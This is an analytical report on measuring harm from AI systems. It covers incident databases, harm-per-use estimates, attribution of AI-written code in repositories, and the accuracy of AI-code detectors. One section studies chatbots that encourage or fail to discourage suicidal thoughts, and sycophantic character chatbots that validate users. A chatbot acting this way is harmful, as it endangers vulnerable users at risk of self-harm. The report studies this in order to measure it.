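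The share of incidents that reaches the database changes over time. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The OECD tries to account for this by also reporting incidents as a percentage of all AI news, and notes that the percentage has fallen. But it could have fallen because AI did less harm or because journalists wrote more about AI companies' share prices. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, more cautiously treats the monitor's data as a record of media coverage.

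Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well the AI Incident Database tracks a harm that companies must report. Firms that test self-driving cars in California must report collisions to the state, and the researchers compared these reports with the database's self-driving incidents from 2019 to early 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 reports, and the two series were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The test is somewhat unfair, because the database's series seems to include crashes outside California and crashes involving Teslas whose drivers were still responsible for watching the road. But anyone who relied on the database's total would face the same mixture.

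To calculate a rate of harm, analysts also have to choose a denominator. Santoro explains that in a hospital, we could divide the same number of injuries by the number of AI outputs, the number of decisions clinicians made in response to those outputs, or the number of patient visits that involved AI. For code, the denominator could be lines, pull requests or deployments. An assistant that wrote twice as many lines for the same job, with the same number of faults, would look safer per line but not per job.

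When nobody has counted how often AI is used, researchers look for a substitute measure. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure to deepfakes from the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that GitHub users had given to eight popular software projects. Stars probably measure programmers' interest better than they measure how many fakes people made.

### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate harm and use separately. They start with a monitoring question in a fixed form: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many risk events occur in this period? For code, the question might be how many of the payment pages that developers changed with an AI assistant crash each year. To write the question, the analyst has to decide what counts as a harm, and as an opportunity for harm, before looking for numbers.

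The analyst then estimates total harm (H) and exposure (E) for two periods, using the best evidence available. Tier 1 evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. Tier 2 is a combination of partial sources, and tier 3 is a plausible range given by experts. If that range spans more than a factor of a hundred, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains (tier 4). Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

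Harm per use is H divided by E, so it rises only if harm grows faster than exposure. If harm doubles while use triples, harm per use falls by a third. The two trends place each question in one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Close monitoring |
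| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Targeted protection |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue current measures |

The names need care. A harm can be "mitigating" while the number of victims grows every year, if use grows faster still.

The method sometimes gives no answer. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out how many large financial firms suffer data breaches in attacks that use AI. Verizon's yearly report on breaches recorded 927 in the financial sector one year and 1,300 the next, but no source separates breaches by whether the attackers used AI. The AI Incident Database had one matching incident for the first year and two for the second. The researchers left the question unclassified, which seems right, because a rise in breaches alone doesn't show what part AI played.

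### Chatbots and self-harm

The same researchers' main example is people who turn to chatbots for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations with US users the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and they compare 2024 with 2025. Here, "harm" means a bad reply, not an injury or a death.

The databases supplied the lower bounds. A language model searching the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents in 2024, both suicides, and 12 in 2025. Of those 12, six concerned individual people, three were safety tests in which chatbots gave bad replies, and three were broad reports covering many people. The model estimated that the 12 incidents involved between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Two of the broad reports account for nearly all of these harms, and one of them relies on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs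 of suicidal thoughts. Those users were at risk of a bad reply, but the statement doesn't show how many received one, so even 10,014 is not a reliable minimum.

The OECD's monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and broad reports, one case remained for 2024, with a harm count of one, and three remained for 2025, with a harm count of four. Most of the apparent tenfold rise came from how the monitor creates records.

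For the main estimate, the researchers combined partial sources (tier 2). They began with ChatGPT's weekly users, its share of chatbot traffic and the proportion of its users in the United States. From these they estimated that chatbots had about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. These figures probably double-count people who use several chatbots. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to the January 2024 estimate gives about 51,000 people a week.

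OpenAI had also published test results for its models. The researchers used them to estimate that ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were bad 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these shares to all chatbots and added up the months:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
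| Harm: conversations with bad replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The number of bad replies rose while the rate fell by almost half, so the trajectory is "mitigating". The researchers then allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. In simulations that allowed for these errors, "mitigating" received 58.6% of the weight, "escalating" 9.8%, and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. The researchers describe their confidence as medium.

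The size of the harm is less certain than this suggests. OpenAI tested ChatGPT on conversations it called challenging, so the share of bad replies in ordinary conversations may be well below 60%. Other chatbots may behave differently from ChatGPT. Character chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, tend to agree with users and validate their thinking.

The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies, so a mistake in the number of users would affect both harm and exposure and largely cancel out of the rate. The rate therefore falls mainly because the share of bad replies is assumed to drop from 60% to 8%. The simulations drew harm and exposure independently, so they don't reflect the link between the two.

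### How many would have come to harm anyway?

Even an exact count of bad replies would not show how many people went on to harm themselves, or how many would have done so without a chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis should subtract any harm that AI prevents by displacing other causes, but they don't estimate this prevented harm.

When code causes an incident, it is often hard to establish whether an AI wrote it. Chatbot companies often keep conversations, so investigators can establish what the model wrote and when. They can sometimes also see how the person responded to each message, which is evidence of how the chatbot may have contributed to the harm. But the logs don't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. They might have called a helpline, searched the web, confided in a friend or told nobody, and each alternative would have carried a different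 risk.

Suppose that 100,000 people discuss suicidal thoughts with a chatbot in a year and 500 of them later injure themselves (these numbers are invented). If 400 of the 100,000 would have injured themselves without the chatbot, it raised the total by 100, and if 600 would have, it lowered the total by 100. The logs and news stories could look the same either way. A database might list some of the 500 in both cases, but it would list none of the people the chatbot persuaded to seek help, because a harm that never came close to happening doesn't count as an incident.

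To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know what happens to similar people who don't use chatbots. Comparing all users with all non-users wouldn't be enough. If people in greater distress are more likely to confide in chatbots, users would be injured more often even if chatbots had no effect.

### What the databases are good for

Incident databases are more useful for learning what kinds of harm occur than for estimating how often they occur. One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of harm exists. In September 2026, for example, the OECD listed a case in which a traffic camera in Bengaluru mistook a guitar on a motorcyclist's back for a passenger without a helmet, which led to a fine. If the report is accurate, it shows that such cameras can make this mistake and roughly how it happens, but not how often.

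Few incident records explain how a failure happened in enough detail for an engineer to prevent the next one. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents and agreed with earlier critics that media reports generally lack the necessary technical information. Companies seldom supply it. After the AI Incident Database began recording public responses from developers and deployers, only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

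Official investigations can fill gaps in incident databases. Richards and colleagues point to a study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Regulators had published detailed reports on the crash, and the study used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Software failures rarely get this kind of investigation.

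Databases can also set a minimum for the number of incidents that involved AI, once somebody has removed the duplicates and read each case. For example, the OECD's three remaining cases from 2025 indicate that at least three incidents of self-harm, suicide or murder-suicide in the United States that year reportedly involved a chatbot. Chatbots may have caused fewer of these three incidents, or none, because nobody has established what would have happened without the chatbot. Even a minimum for AI involvement is hard to set for faulty code, since somebody must first find out whether a model wrote it.

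## What traces does AI leave in a code repository?

An investigator trying to find out whether a model wrote faulty code would usually start with the repository's history. Some AI tools add a signature there, some leave only a settings file, and some leave nothing, so a missing signature is very weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

### Four kinds of trace

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories and sorted the traces of AI tools into four kinds: bot accounts, commit-message signatures, author-name suffixes and configuration files.

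An agent with a bot account commits under its own name and email address, so the repository's history lists it as the author. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, works this way.

Other tools add a signature to the commit message. Replit, a service for building apps, adds the words "Generated by Replit", which the researchers found in 385,668 commits in their December 2024 copy of the archive. Co-author trailers, like the one that named Claude in Moonwell's pull request, are also signatures.

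Commits made with Aider, an assistant that runs in a terminal, carry the developer's own name followed by "(aider)". The same copy of the archive had 25,215 such commits by 355 developers. Only four projects contained an Aider configuration file, so a search for that file would have missed nearly all of these commits.

Some assistants leave only a configuration file, which holds their settings or standing instructions. GitHub Copilot's instruction file was in 92,276 projects in December 2024, but Copilot left a trace in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

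A tool can leave several kinds of trace, so the count depends on how many a researcher looks for. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a search for the bot account found 28,154 commits in the October 2025 archive. Also searching for signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157, about thirty times as many. Most of the bot account's commits (21,971) also had a message signature, so the message search alone would have missed only about 6,000 of them.

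The thirtyfold gap applies to Claude Code, which usually commits under the developer's name and adds a trailer. Most of the other agents leave one main kind of trace, so a single well-chosen search finds a larger share of what the combined searches can find.

### How far can we trust the count?

The researchers labelled 495 matches by hand to check their searches. The table gives the precision of each search, the share of its matches that were genuine.

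| Trace | October 2025 archive | April 2026 archive |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% | 100% |
| Commit-message signature | 75% | 90.5% |
| Author-name suffix | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | – | 92% |

Names cause some of the errors. A search for authors called Claude, for example, also finds people called Claude.

Khosravani and Mockus call 850,157 a lower bound, but that is right only if false matches are rare. The 75% in the table pools several tools, so it doesn't measure the precision of the Claude Code search. Even if a quarter of the commits that the message search added were false matches, about 645,000 would remain, or 23 times the bot account's total. It is therefore safe to conclude that a bot-account search misses most of Claude Code's work, though the exact multiple is uncertain.

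The searches' recall, the share of all AI-assisted commits that they find, is unknown because nobody has a complete list of those commits. The 3.3% figure for the bot-account search is its share of the commits that the combined searches find.

That share may be small. Among projects with at least one AI-marked commit, marked commits rose from 1.6% of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. In a 2023 GitHub survey that the researchers cite, 92% of developers said they used AI coding tools. The two figures measure different things, since a developer who asks an assistant one question a month would count as a user, but it would be surprising if so many users produced so few AI-assisted commits. The rise in marked commits could also come partly from tools marking a larger share of their commits, just as a count of incidents can rise because journalists report more of them.

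### Why commits and pull requests give different answers

Researchers can also count AI's work by looking for pull requests that agents opened. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts with AIDev, a separate dataset of 932,791 such pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The two sources give almost opposite pictures of which tools people use:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the October 2025 archive |
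|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

AIDev listed 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests, but the commit search found Codex in only 37 of them. Counting pull requests, meanwhile, misses 79% of the repositories where commits show that Claude Code was used. The periods covered differ by a few months, but that can't explain gaps this large.

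The researchers attribute this to squash-merging, which combines the commits in a pull request, often several, into one new commit on the main branch with a single message. Unless somebody, or the hosting site, copies the agent's name into that message, the main branch's history doesn't show the agent's involvement. The pull request still shows where the code came from, but it is stored on a site such as GitHub, not in the history that people download with the code.

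Squash-merging is probably only part of the explanation for the Codex count. The researchers first searched commit messages for the word "codex", which brought up unrelated projects with that name. They then narrowed the search to two exact phrases, so the count of 843 leaves out any Codex commit with different wording.

The choice of source also affects what kind of work AI seems to do. Devin, an agent made by Cognition, appears often in both sources. Among its pull requests whose titles gave a type of work, 45% added features and 27% fixed bugs. Among its commits, 21% added features and 46% fixed bugs. A comparison of how often AI and human changes fail could therefore depend on the source, because each has a different mix of tasks and some tasks may be riskier than others.

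AI work can also go undetected in pull requests. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) recognise Codex, Copilot and Cursor by the prefix of the branch name, such as "codex/". They recognise Devin by its bot account and Claude Code by a co-author line in the pull request's text. They treat any pull request without one of these signs as human, unless a bot account opened it. If a developer deletes Claude's co-author line or renames a Codex branch, the AI's work is counted as human. Such errors weaken any comparison of AI and human work, including Khosravani and Mockus's comparison of defects, which uses commits.

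### What a trailer proves

As in the Moonwell case, a trailer covers a whole commit and doesn't identify which lines the tool wrote. It also doesn't show whether the developer rewrote those lines before saving, or who decided what the code should do. If the online shop's developer told the assistant that every address has a postcode, the assistant based the faulty line on the developer's mistaken assumption.

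Khosravani and Mockus examined 146 genuine message signatures and judged that seven (4.8%) were on commits that a person had written with some help from an agent. They classed the rest as the agent's own commits, but this class includes commits that an agent had only formatted automatically, and they did not determine who wrote each line. They sensibly advise reading a signature as a sign that an agent "touched" the commit, not that it wrote all of it.

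A configuration file is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that somebody set the project up for an assistant. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had a commit with a Claude signature. The rest may have used Claude without leaving a signature, or never used it.

A missing trailer doesn't by itself show that a commit was made without AI. A developer can paste code from a chat window, accept a suggestion from a tool that doesn't add a trailer, lose the trailer in a squash merge, or delete it for fear of how colleagues will react. How much an investigator can learn from a missing trace depends on recall, the share of AI-assisted commits that have a trace. Suppose AI helped with 50 of a project's 100 commits but left a trace in only five. AI then helped with 45 of the 95 commits without a trace, so finding no trace lowers the chance of AI involvement only from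 50% to 47%. If AI had left a trace in 45 of its 50 commits, finding none would lower the chance to 9%. An investigator who doesn't know the recall can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

### The Linux kernel's tag

A project could make a missing trailer more informative by requiring one for all AI-assisted work. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried this in 2026. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a late 2025 meeting of the maintainers, who decide which changes go into the kernel. Under the rule, which arrived with Linux 7.0, contributors were to add an "Assisted-by" tag to the commit message, naming the AI tool and model version. The rule depended on contributors' honesty, and Sasha Levin, who had promised to write the policy down, did not commit to enforcing it.

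In July 2026, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026) replaced the tool and version in the tag with "LLM" (large language model). Brauner argued that the old format gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. But the version would have helped anyone checking whether a particular model tended to make a particular mistake.

Another kernel developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested adding what the person had used the model for, such as design, code or tests. This would probably have helped investigators more than the model's name. If a model wrote only the tests, it didn't write the faulty line, though its tests may have failed to catch the fault. As of early September, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* did not include the suggestion.

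That month, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, joked that AI was easy to blame for an unusually large test release. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a tag for marking AI use, which nobody had checked. Counting the tags would have been a sensible start, but it could have given only a minimum, since contributors may have left the tag off.

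*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the maintainers decided in October to drop the requirement. In the mailing-list thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), the argument for removal was that the data were flawed and that nobody had a clear purpose for collecting them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that the tag was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel. In the discussion of Brauner's change, one developer also raised the problem of enforcement, writing that contributors could deny using AI and that there was "no definite proof" even when a patch showed many signs of it.

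Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. According to a report by the news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. LPAR complains that it will now be hard to tell whether a model introduced a defect. The complaint is partly right, because a tag in the commit message stays with the change when somebody copies the commit to another branch, while an investigator has to search for the matching email. But even under the old rule, a tag did not show which lines a model wrote, and an untagged patch could have come from a model.

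By November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer mentioned the tag. A person must still add a "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility for the contribution, and AI agents may not add that line. So readers can reliably tell from the kernel's history who is responsible for each change, but not whether a model wrote it.

### Recording authorship line by line

Newer tools try to record whether a person or an AI wrote each line of code as it is written. Two of the best documented are Agent Trace, a common format for these records, and Git AI, a program that creates them.

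*Agent Trace* (2026), a proposal from the code-editor company Cursor, describes a record that labels ranges of lines in each file as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The record can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. For the shop's page, an investigator would use Git, the program that manages the repository, to find the commit that last changed the faulty line. The investigator would then open the record for that commit, find the range containing the line and read the linked conversation, which would show whether the developer had told the assistant that every address has a postcode.

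Most of these details are optional. A valid record can state only that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, without identifying the model or the conversation. The "mixed" label doesn't show whether a person fixed the assistant's code or broke it.

Agent Trace relies on the makers of coding tools to produce the records, and lets them decide where to keep the records and how to handle merges. Line numbers refer to one version of a file, so they become wrong as the file changes. A record can therefore include a hash, a short code calculated from the text of the lines. The hash still matches if somebody moves the lines to another file unchanged, but editing even one character changes it.

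con/serve's *Git AI* lists Cursor, Cognition, Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules team as backers of the format. But in April 2026 a review by the consultancy Thoughtworks, *Agent Trace* (2026), reported only early interest and rated the format "Assess", a level for technology worth exploring. In late November the format was still at version 0.1.0, a draft open for comment.

Each time a supported agent edits a file, Git AI compares the file with its last saved state and marks the new lines as AI-written. It marks changes made between the agent's edits as human. When the developer commits, Git AI stores the results in a Git note, which is attached to the commit but separate from its message. The note lists line ranges, the agent, the model and a link to the full session.

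Git identifies each commit by a code that changes whenever somebody rewrites the commit, so a squash-merge would leave an ordinary note attached to the old commits. Git AI works out where the lines went and writes a new note. If this works as described, it solves the problem that seems to have hidden so much of Codex's work. Git AI still doesn't handle some cases, including one of Git's commands for moving files and some for rewriting history. Merges made by clicking a button on a website also need separate handling, because they don't happen on the developer's computer.

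Git AI depends on the makers of agents to mark their agents' edits and on every developer on a team to install it. If the shop's developer had copied the forty lines from a chatbot in a web browser, Git AI would presumably have recorded them as human, because no supported agent edited the file. That false record might mislead an investigator more than having no record would.

A similar tool, agentdiff, adds a cryptographic signature to each record. The signature can show whether somebody changed the record after signing, but not whether the record was accurate to begin with.

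Nobody has published a good count of how many projects keep line-level records. In November 2026, Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* listed support for ten coding tools and showed about 2,900 GitHub stars, which measure interest better than use. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) noted that OpenAI hired the company's founders in September. Git AI is now part of OpenAI, and if OpenAI builds line-level records into Codex, many more developers could have them. Some companies may also have private figures, since Cursor offers business customers a dashboard showing how much committed code AI wrote. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* describes this dashboard as separate from Agent Trace.

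### Build attestations and lists of components

Two older kinds of record help trace software after it leaves the repository. A signed build attestation is a statement that a particular file came from a particular commit, usually issued by the service that turns the source code into a finished program. It includes a hash of the file, so it applies to exact copies but not to altered ones. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components, normally with their versions and suppliers.

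Neither an attestation nor a software bill of materials (SBOM) normally shows whether a person or a model wrote the code. If the shop had bought its payment page from a supplier, an attestation could lead an investigator from the crashed page to the right commit, where a trailer or a line-level record might show AI's part. An SBOM could show that the page used an outside component to check addresses, but it would probably not list forty lines that a developer had pasted in, because those lines have no name or version number of their own.

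Both records depend on the cooperation of the software's producer. An attestation also needs a build service that can sign it, and the producer has to update the SBOM whenever components change. Both are more widely adopted than line-level AI records, though adoption is still uneven. npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages, accept attestations but don't require them for every package. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require SBOMs for most software and connected devices sold in the EU, but manufacturers will not have to publish them.

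## Can AI-written code be recognised from the code alone?

When a repository's history has no trace of an AI tool, an investigator can still run the code through a detector, a classifier that guesses from the code alone whether a model wrote it. Detectors can be very accurate on code that resembles their training data, but they are much less accurate on other code. Researchers also use detectors to count AI-written code and to compare how often it fails with how often human-written code fails. Detection errors can hide a real difference between the two or create a false one.

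### How detectors work

Unless a model's maker has added a watermark, a detector has to rely on unintended patterns in the code. One approach uses token probabilities. A language model processes code as a series of tokens (words, symbols or parts of words) and can estimate how likely each token is, given the ones before it. Models mostly write likely tokens, so a file with very few surprising ones is more likely to be AI-written. This approach needs no labelled examples, but someone still has to choose the score above which a file counts as AI-written.

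Another approach measures style, such as the number of comments and blank lines and the length of variable names. The detector may also build a syntax tree, a diagram of the code's structure, and record how many loops the code contains or how deeply its parts are nested. A simple classifier then learns which combinations of these features are more common in AI code.

Researchers can also take a neural network already trained on a large amount of code and train it further on samples labelled "human" or "AI". Training determines which features the network uses, and these may be poor. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) found that its trained detectors gave too much weight to the standard templates of programming contests. Such features work well on contest code but badly on other code, such as that of a payment page.

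### Why code is harder than prose

Someone can word the postcode rule in many ways in an email but has far fewer choices when writing it as code. The programming language's grammar and the project's conventions dictate many of the tokens, so human code is also full of likely tokens. Many teams then run a formatter, a program that rewrites spacing and line breaks to a fixed standard, which erases some of the remaining evidence of style. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared ten detectors in *CodeMirage* and found that those based on token probabilities did worst.

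Models also learn to write code from human code. In one of Orel and colleagues' tests, the best detector labelled as human 48% of the output of StarCoder, a family of models trained mainly on open-source code. Further training to follow instructions may give a model a more recognisable style. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports a small difference of this kind. Its detector misclassified 4.1% of samples from the base version of one IBM model and 2.6% of those from the version trained to follow instructions.

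People and models often write a file together. Orel and colleagues included "hybrid" samples, human code that a model completed or rewrote. Their best detector recognised only 39% of these as hybrid and labelled 58% as entirely AI-written. If the shop's assistant had added forty lines to a page that a person wrote, a detector might flag the whole page, which wouldn't show who wrote the faulty line.

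### How detectors do on unfamiliar code

SemEval-2026 Task 13, a research competition, tested detectors on code unlike their training data. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), teams had 500,000 training samples of short algorithmic code, about 457,000 of them in Python. The test set added five more languages, along with research and production code. The organisers scored entries by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results across the two labels. A perfect score is 1. The detector described in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) scored 0.993 on familiar code and 0.845 on the test set. The entry described in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) scored 0.737 and placed sixth out of 81 teams.

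Detectors did far worse in AICD Bench, a collection of two million code samples from people and 77 models. The average macro-F1 was 0.63 when both the programming language and the type of software were familiar. It fell to 0.42 when only the language was new, and to 0.20 when only the type of software was new. Over the whole test set, random guessing scored 0.46, higher than every detector the researchers trained.

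Several of those detectors scored exactly 0.18, the score a detector would get by giving every sample the less common label. That label was presumably AI, because some human samples fooled every detector, while no AI sample did. A detector that labels everything as AI never misses AI code, so this pattern is weak evidence for Orel and colleagues' conclusion that detectors are good at identifying AI code.

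*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) found the same fault in two specialised detectors, which labelled almost all the code as AI-written and were right only half the time. General-purpose language models did better when Djire asked them to judge the code, but their reliability depended on the judging model, the prompt and the model that had written the code. Orel and colleagues also got their best result on unfamiliar code (0.62) by asking a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to reason step by step, although they tried this on only 5% of the data. Newer models may be better judges, but they may also write code that is harder to recognise.

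Guo and colleagues tested whether detectors could recognise disguised AI code. They asked models to rename variables, change the layout and rewrite the logic without changing what the code did. When the disguised code came from models that were not in the detectors' training data, the average F1 score was only about 0.65 to 0.7. A detector that flagged every file would score 0.67 on a test set that is half AI code.

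An investigator who wants to avoid false accusations can set a stricter threshold, but then the detector misses most AI code. When Guo and colleagues set detectors to flag only 1% of human files, the detectors generally caught fewer than 30% of the AI files.

### Estimating how much code AI wrote

A detector that often gets single files wrong can still help to estimate AI's overall share of the code, as long as researchers know how often it errs. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that AI writes 29% of the Python functions that US developers publish on GitHub (a function is a block of code that does one task). They corrected their detector's results with this formula, which the 2025 preprint of *Who is using AI to code?* derives:

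true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of AI code that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human code that it does not flag. The formula's numerator subtracts the false alarms expected if all the code were human. Its denominator adjusts for the AI code that the detector misses and the human code that AI has replaced.

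Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did not make this correction in *AI Code in the Wild*. They combined five existing detectors, all designed for prose, and ran the combined detector on changes to the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025. In an earlier test on equal numbers of human files from 2008–2010 and files that 11 models wrote for the test, it had a precision of 0.716 and a recall of 0.722.

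These two figures are enough to calculate how often the detector flags human code. It would flag 722 of 1,000 AI files. If those 722 are 71.6% of everything it flags, the total is about 1,008, so the other 286 must be human. With 1,000 human files in the test, the false-alarm rate is 28.6% and the specificity is 71.4%.

If nobody had used AI at all, this detector would therefore still report that AI wrote 28.6% of the files. Applying the formula to the published shares changes them a great deal:

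| Language | Share flagged as AI | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.4% | 38.5% |
| JavaScript, PHP and HTML | about 33% | about 10% |
| C | 27.3% | −3% |
| Java | 25.4% | −7% |

A share can't be negative, so the results for C and Java are compatible with no AI code. They don't prove there was none, because the detector may raise fewer false alarms on real Java files than it did on the test files. If it flagged only 10% of human Java files and still caught 72.2% of AI ones, the true share would be about 25%.

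### Do the error rates carry over?

The correction assumes that the detector makes mistakes on real projects as often as it did on the test set. There is good reason to doubt this. TypeScript, the language with the highest reported AI share, first appeared in 2012, so none of the human test files from 2008–2010 can be in TypeScript, and nobody measured the detector's false-alarm rate for it. If the detector flagged 45% of human TypeScript files, almost all of the apparent AI code in that language would be false alarms.

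The false-alarm rate clearly varies by file type. Wang and colleagues' detector flagged only 9.65% of configuration and data files. If it had wrongly flagged 28.6% of the human-written ones, the total would almost certainly have been higher. The researchers attribute the low share to developers' caution about using AI on files where a small mistake can break a system. Another possible explanation is that prose detectors react differently to lists of settings, which the human test set left out.

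The results for 2022 are the hardest to believe. Wang and colleagues report that AI's "contribution" was between 60% and 68% throughout that year, although GitHub Copilot only went on general sale in the middle of it and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* gives Daniotti and colleagues' estimate for the United States in 2022 as 5%. The two studies cover different developers and languages, and "contribution" is evidently not the same measure as the share of files, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. If Wang and colleagues' figures are shares of flagged code, the correction makes them even less plausible by raising them to between 72% and 90%, so the detector probably produced far more false alarms on this code than on the test set.

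Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several of their main findings depend on the detector's accuracy, and they leave the effect of its errors to future work. A useful start would be to run the detector on older code from the same 1,000 projects, such as code written in 2019. Almost everything it flagged would be a false alarm, so the test would give a separate false-alarm rate for each language and file type.

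Daniotti and colleagues ran a related check on code from before 2022, when any AI use their detector reported was almost certainly an error. They tested whether developers with more flagged code also produced more, and found no statistically significant link, although one result was borderline. This suggests that the detector's mistakes were not concentrated among the most productive developers. The check is weaker evidence about code from newer models, since the detector's AI training samples all came from three OpenAI models.

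### How mislabelling hides a real difference

Errors in labelling also distort comparisons of how often AI and human code fail. Suppose that a company makes 10,000 changes to its software, and AI writes 30% of them. Human changes fail 10% of the time and AI changes 20% of the time, so the true risk ratio (the failure rate with AI divided by the rate without it) is 2. The company has no record of who wrote what, so it sorts the changes with a detector that has Wang and colleagues' error rates:

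| | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Changes AI wrote | 2,166 | 834 |
| Changes people wrote | 2,005 | 4,995 |
| Failures | 634 | 666 |
| Failure rate | 15.2% | 11.4% |

The observed risk ratio is 15.2 divided by 11.4, or about 1.33. Nearly half of the changes labelled AI were written by humans, which lowers the failure rate in that group, and AI changes mislabelled as human raise the rate in the other group. The excess fraction, the share of AI failures beyond what the human baseline predicts, falls from one half to one quarter. Collecting more changes would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the true ratio of 2.

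Daniotti and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in their data. They estimated each developer's use of AI by averaging over several functions. When they averaged over fewer, which made the estimates noisier, the apparent effect of AI on output shrank. They reasonably conclude that the true effects may be larger than the ones they report.

A flag from this detector would prove little about a single incident. In the same table, only 52% of the 4,171 changes labelled AI were written by AI. If the shop's forty lines came from a similar mix of code, a flag would raise the chance that a model wrote them from 30% to 52%, and a "human" label would lower it to 14%. A flag would be stronger evidence at the stricter setting that Guo and colleagues tested. If a detector caught 30% of AI code and flagged only 1% of human code, a flag would raise the chance to about 93%. But the detector would miss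 most AI code, and the 1% rate might not hold for a payment page unlike any code tested in the laboratory.

### When errors exaggerate a difference

The observed ratio moves towards 1 in this example because the detector's mistakes are unrelated to whether the code fails, which might not be true in real projects. Orel and colleagues found that the human code every detector misclassified as AI-written had no obvious AI traits but fell outside the usual patterns. Unusual code might also fail more often, for instance if beginners wrote it or if it solves an unusually hard problem.

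Suppose that AI and human changes in the same company both fail 10% of the time, so AI makes no difference. Suppose also that the human changes the detector mislabels as AI fail 15% of the time, while the other human changes fail 8% of the time. The group labelled AI then has a failure rate of 12.4%, against 8.3% for the group labelled human. The detector's errors alone produce the observed risk ratio of 1.5.

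Detection errors can also make the riskier source look safer. This happens when a detector flags human code as AI-written more often than it flags AI code, because the group labelled "human" then contains a larger share of AI code than the group labelled "AI".

Researchers can work out the true ratio from the observed one if they know the detector's error rates for code that failed and code that didn't. To measure those rates, they need a sample of the same kind of code with known authorship. That sample is hard to get when nobody recorded who wrote the code, which is also when they need a detector.

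### The vulnerabilities blamed on AI

Wang and colleagues also ran their detector on more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities). It attributed more than 75% of the vulnerabilities to people, and therefore fewer than 25% to AI. At its test-set error rates, the detector would flag 28.6% even if people had written all of the code, so the result is compatible with AI having introduced none of these vulnerabilities.

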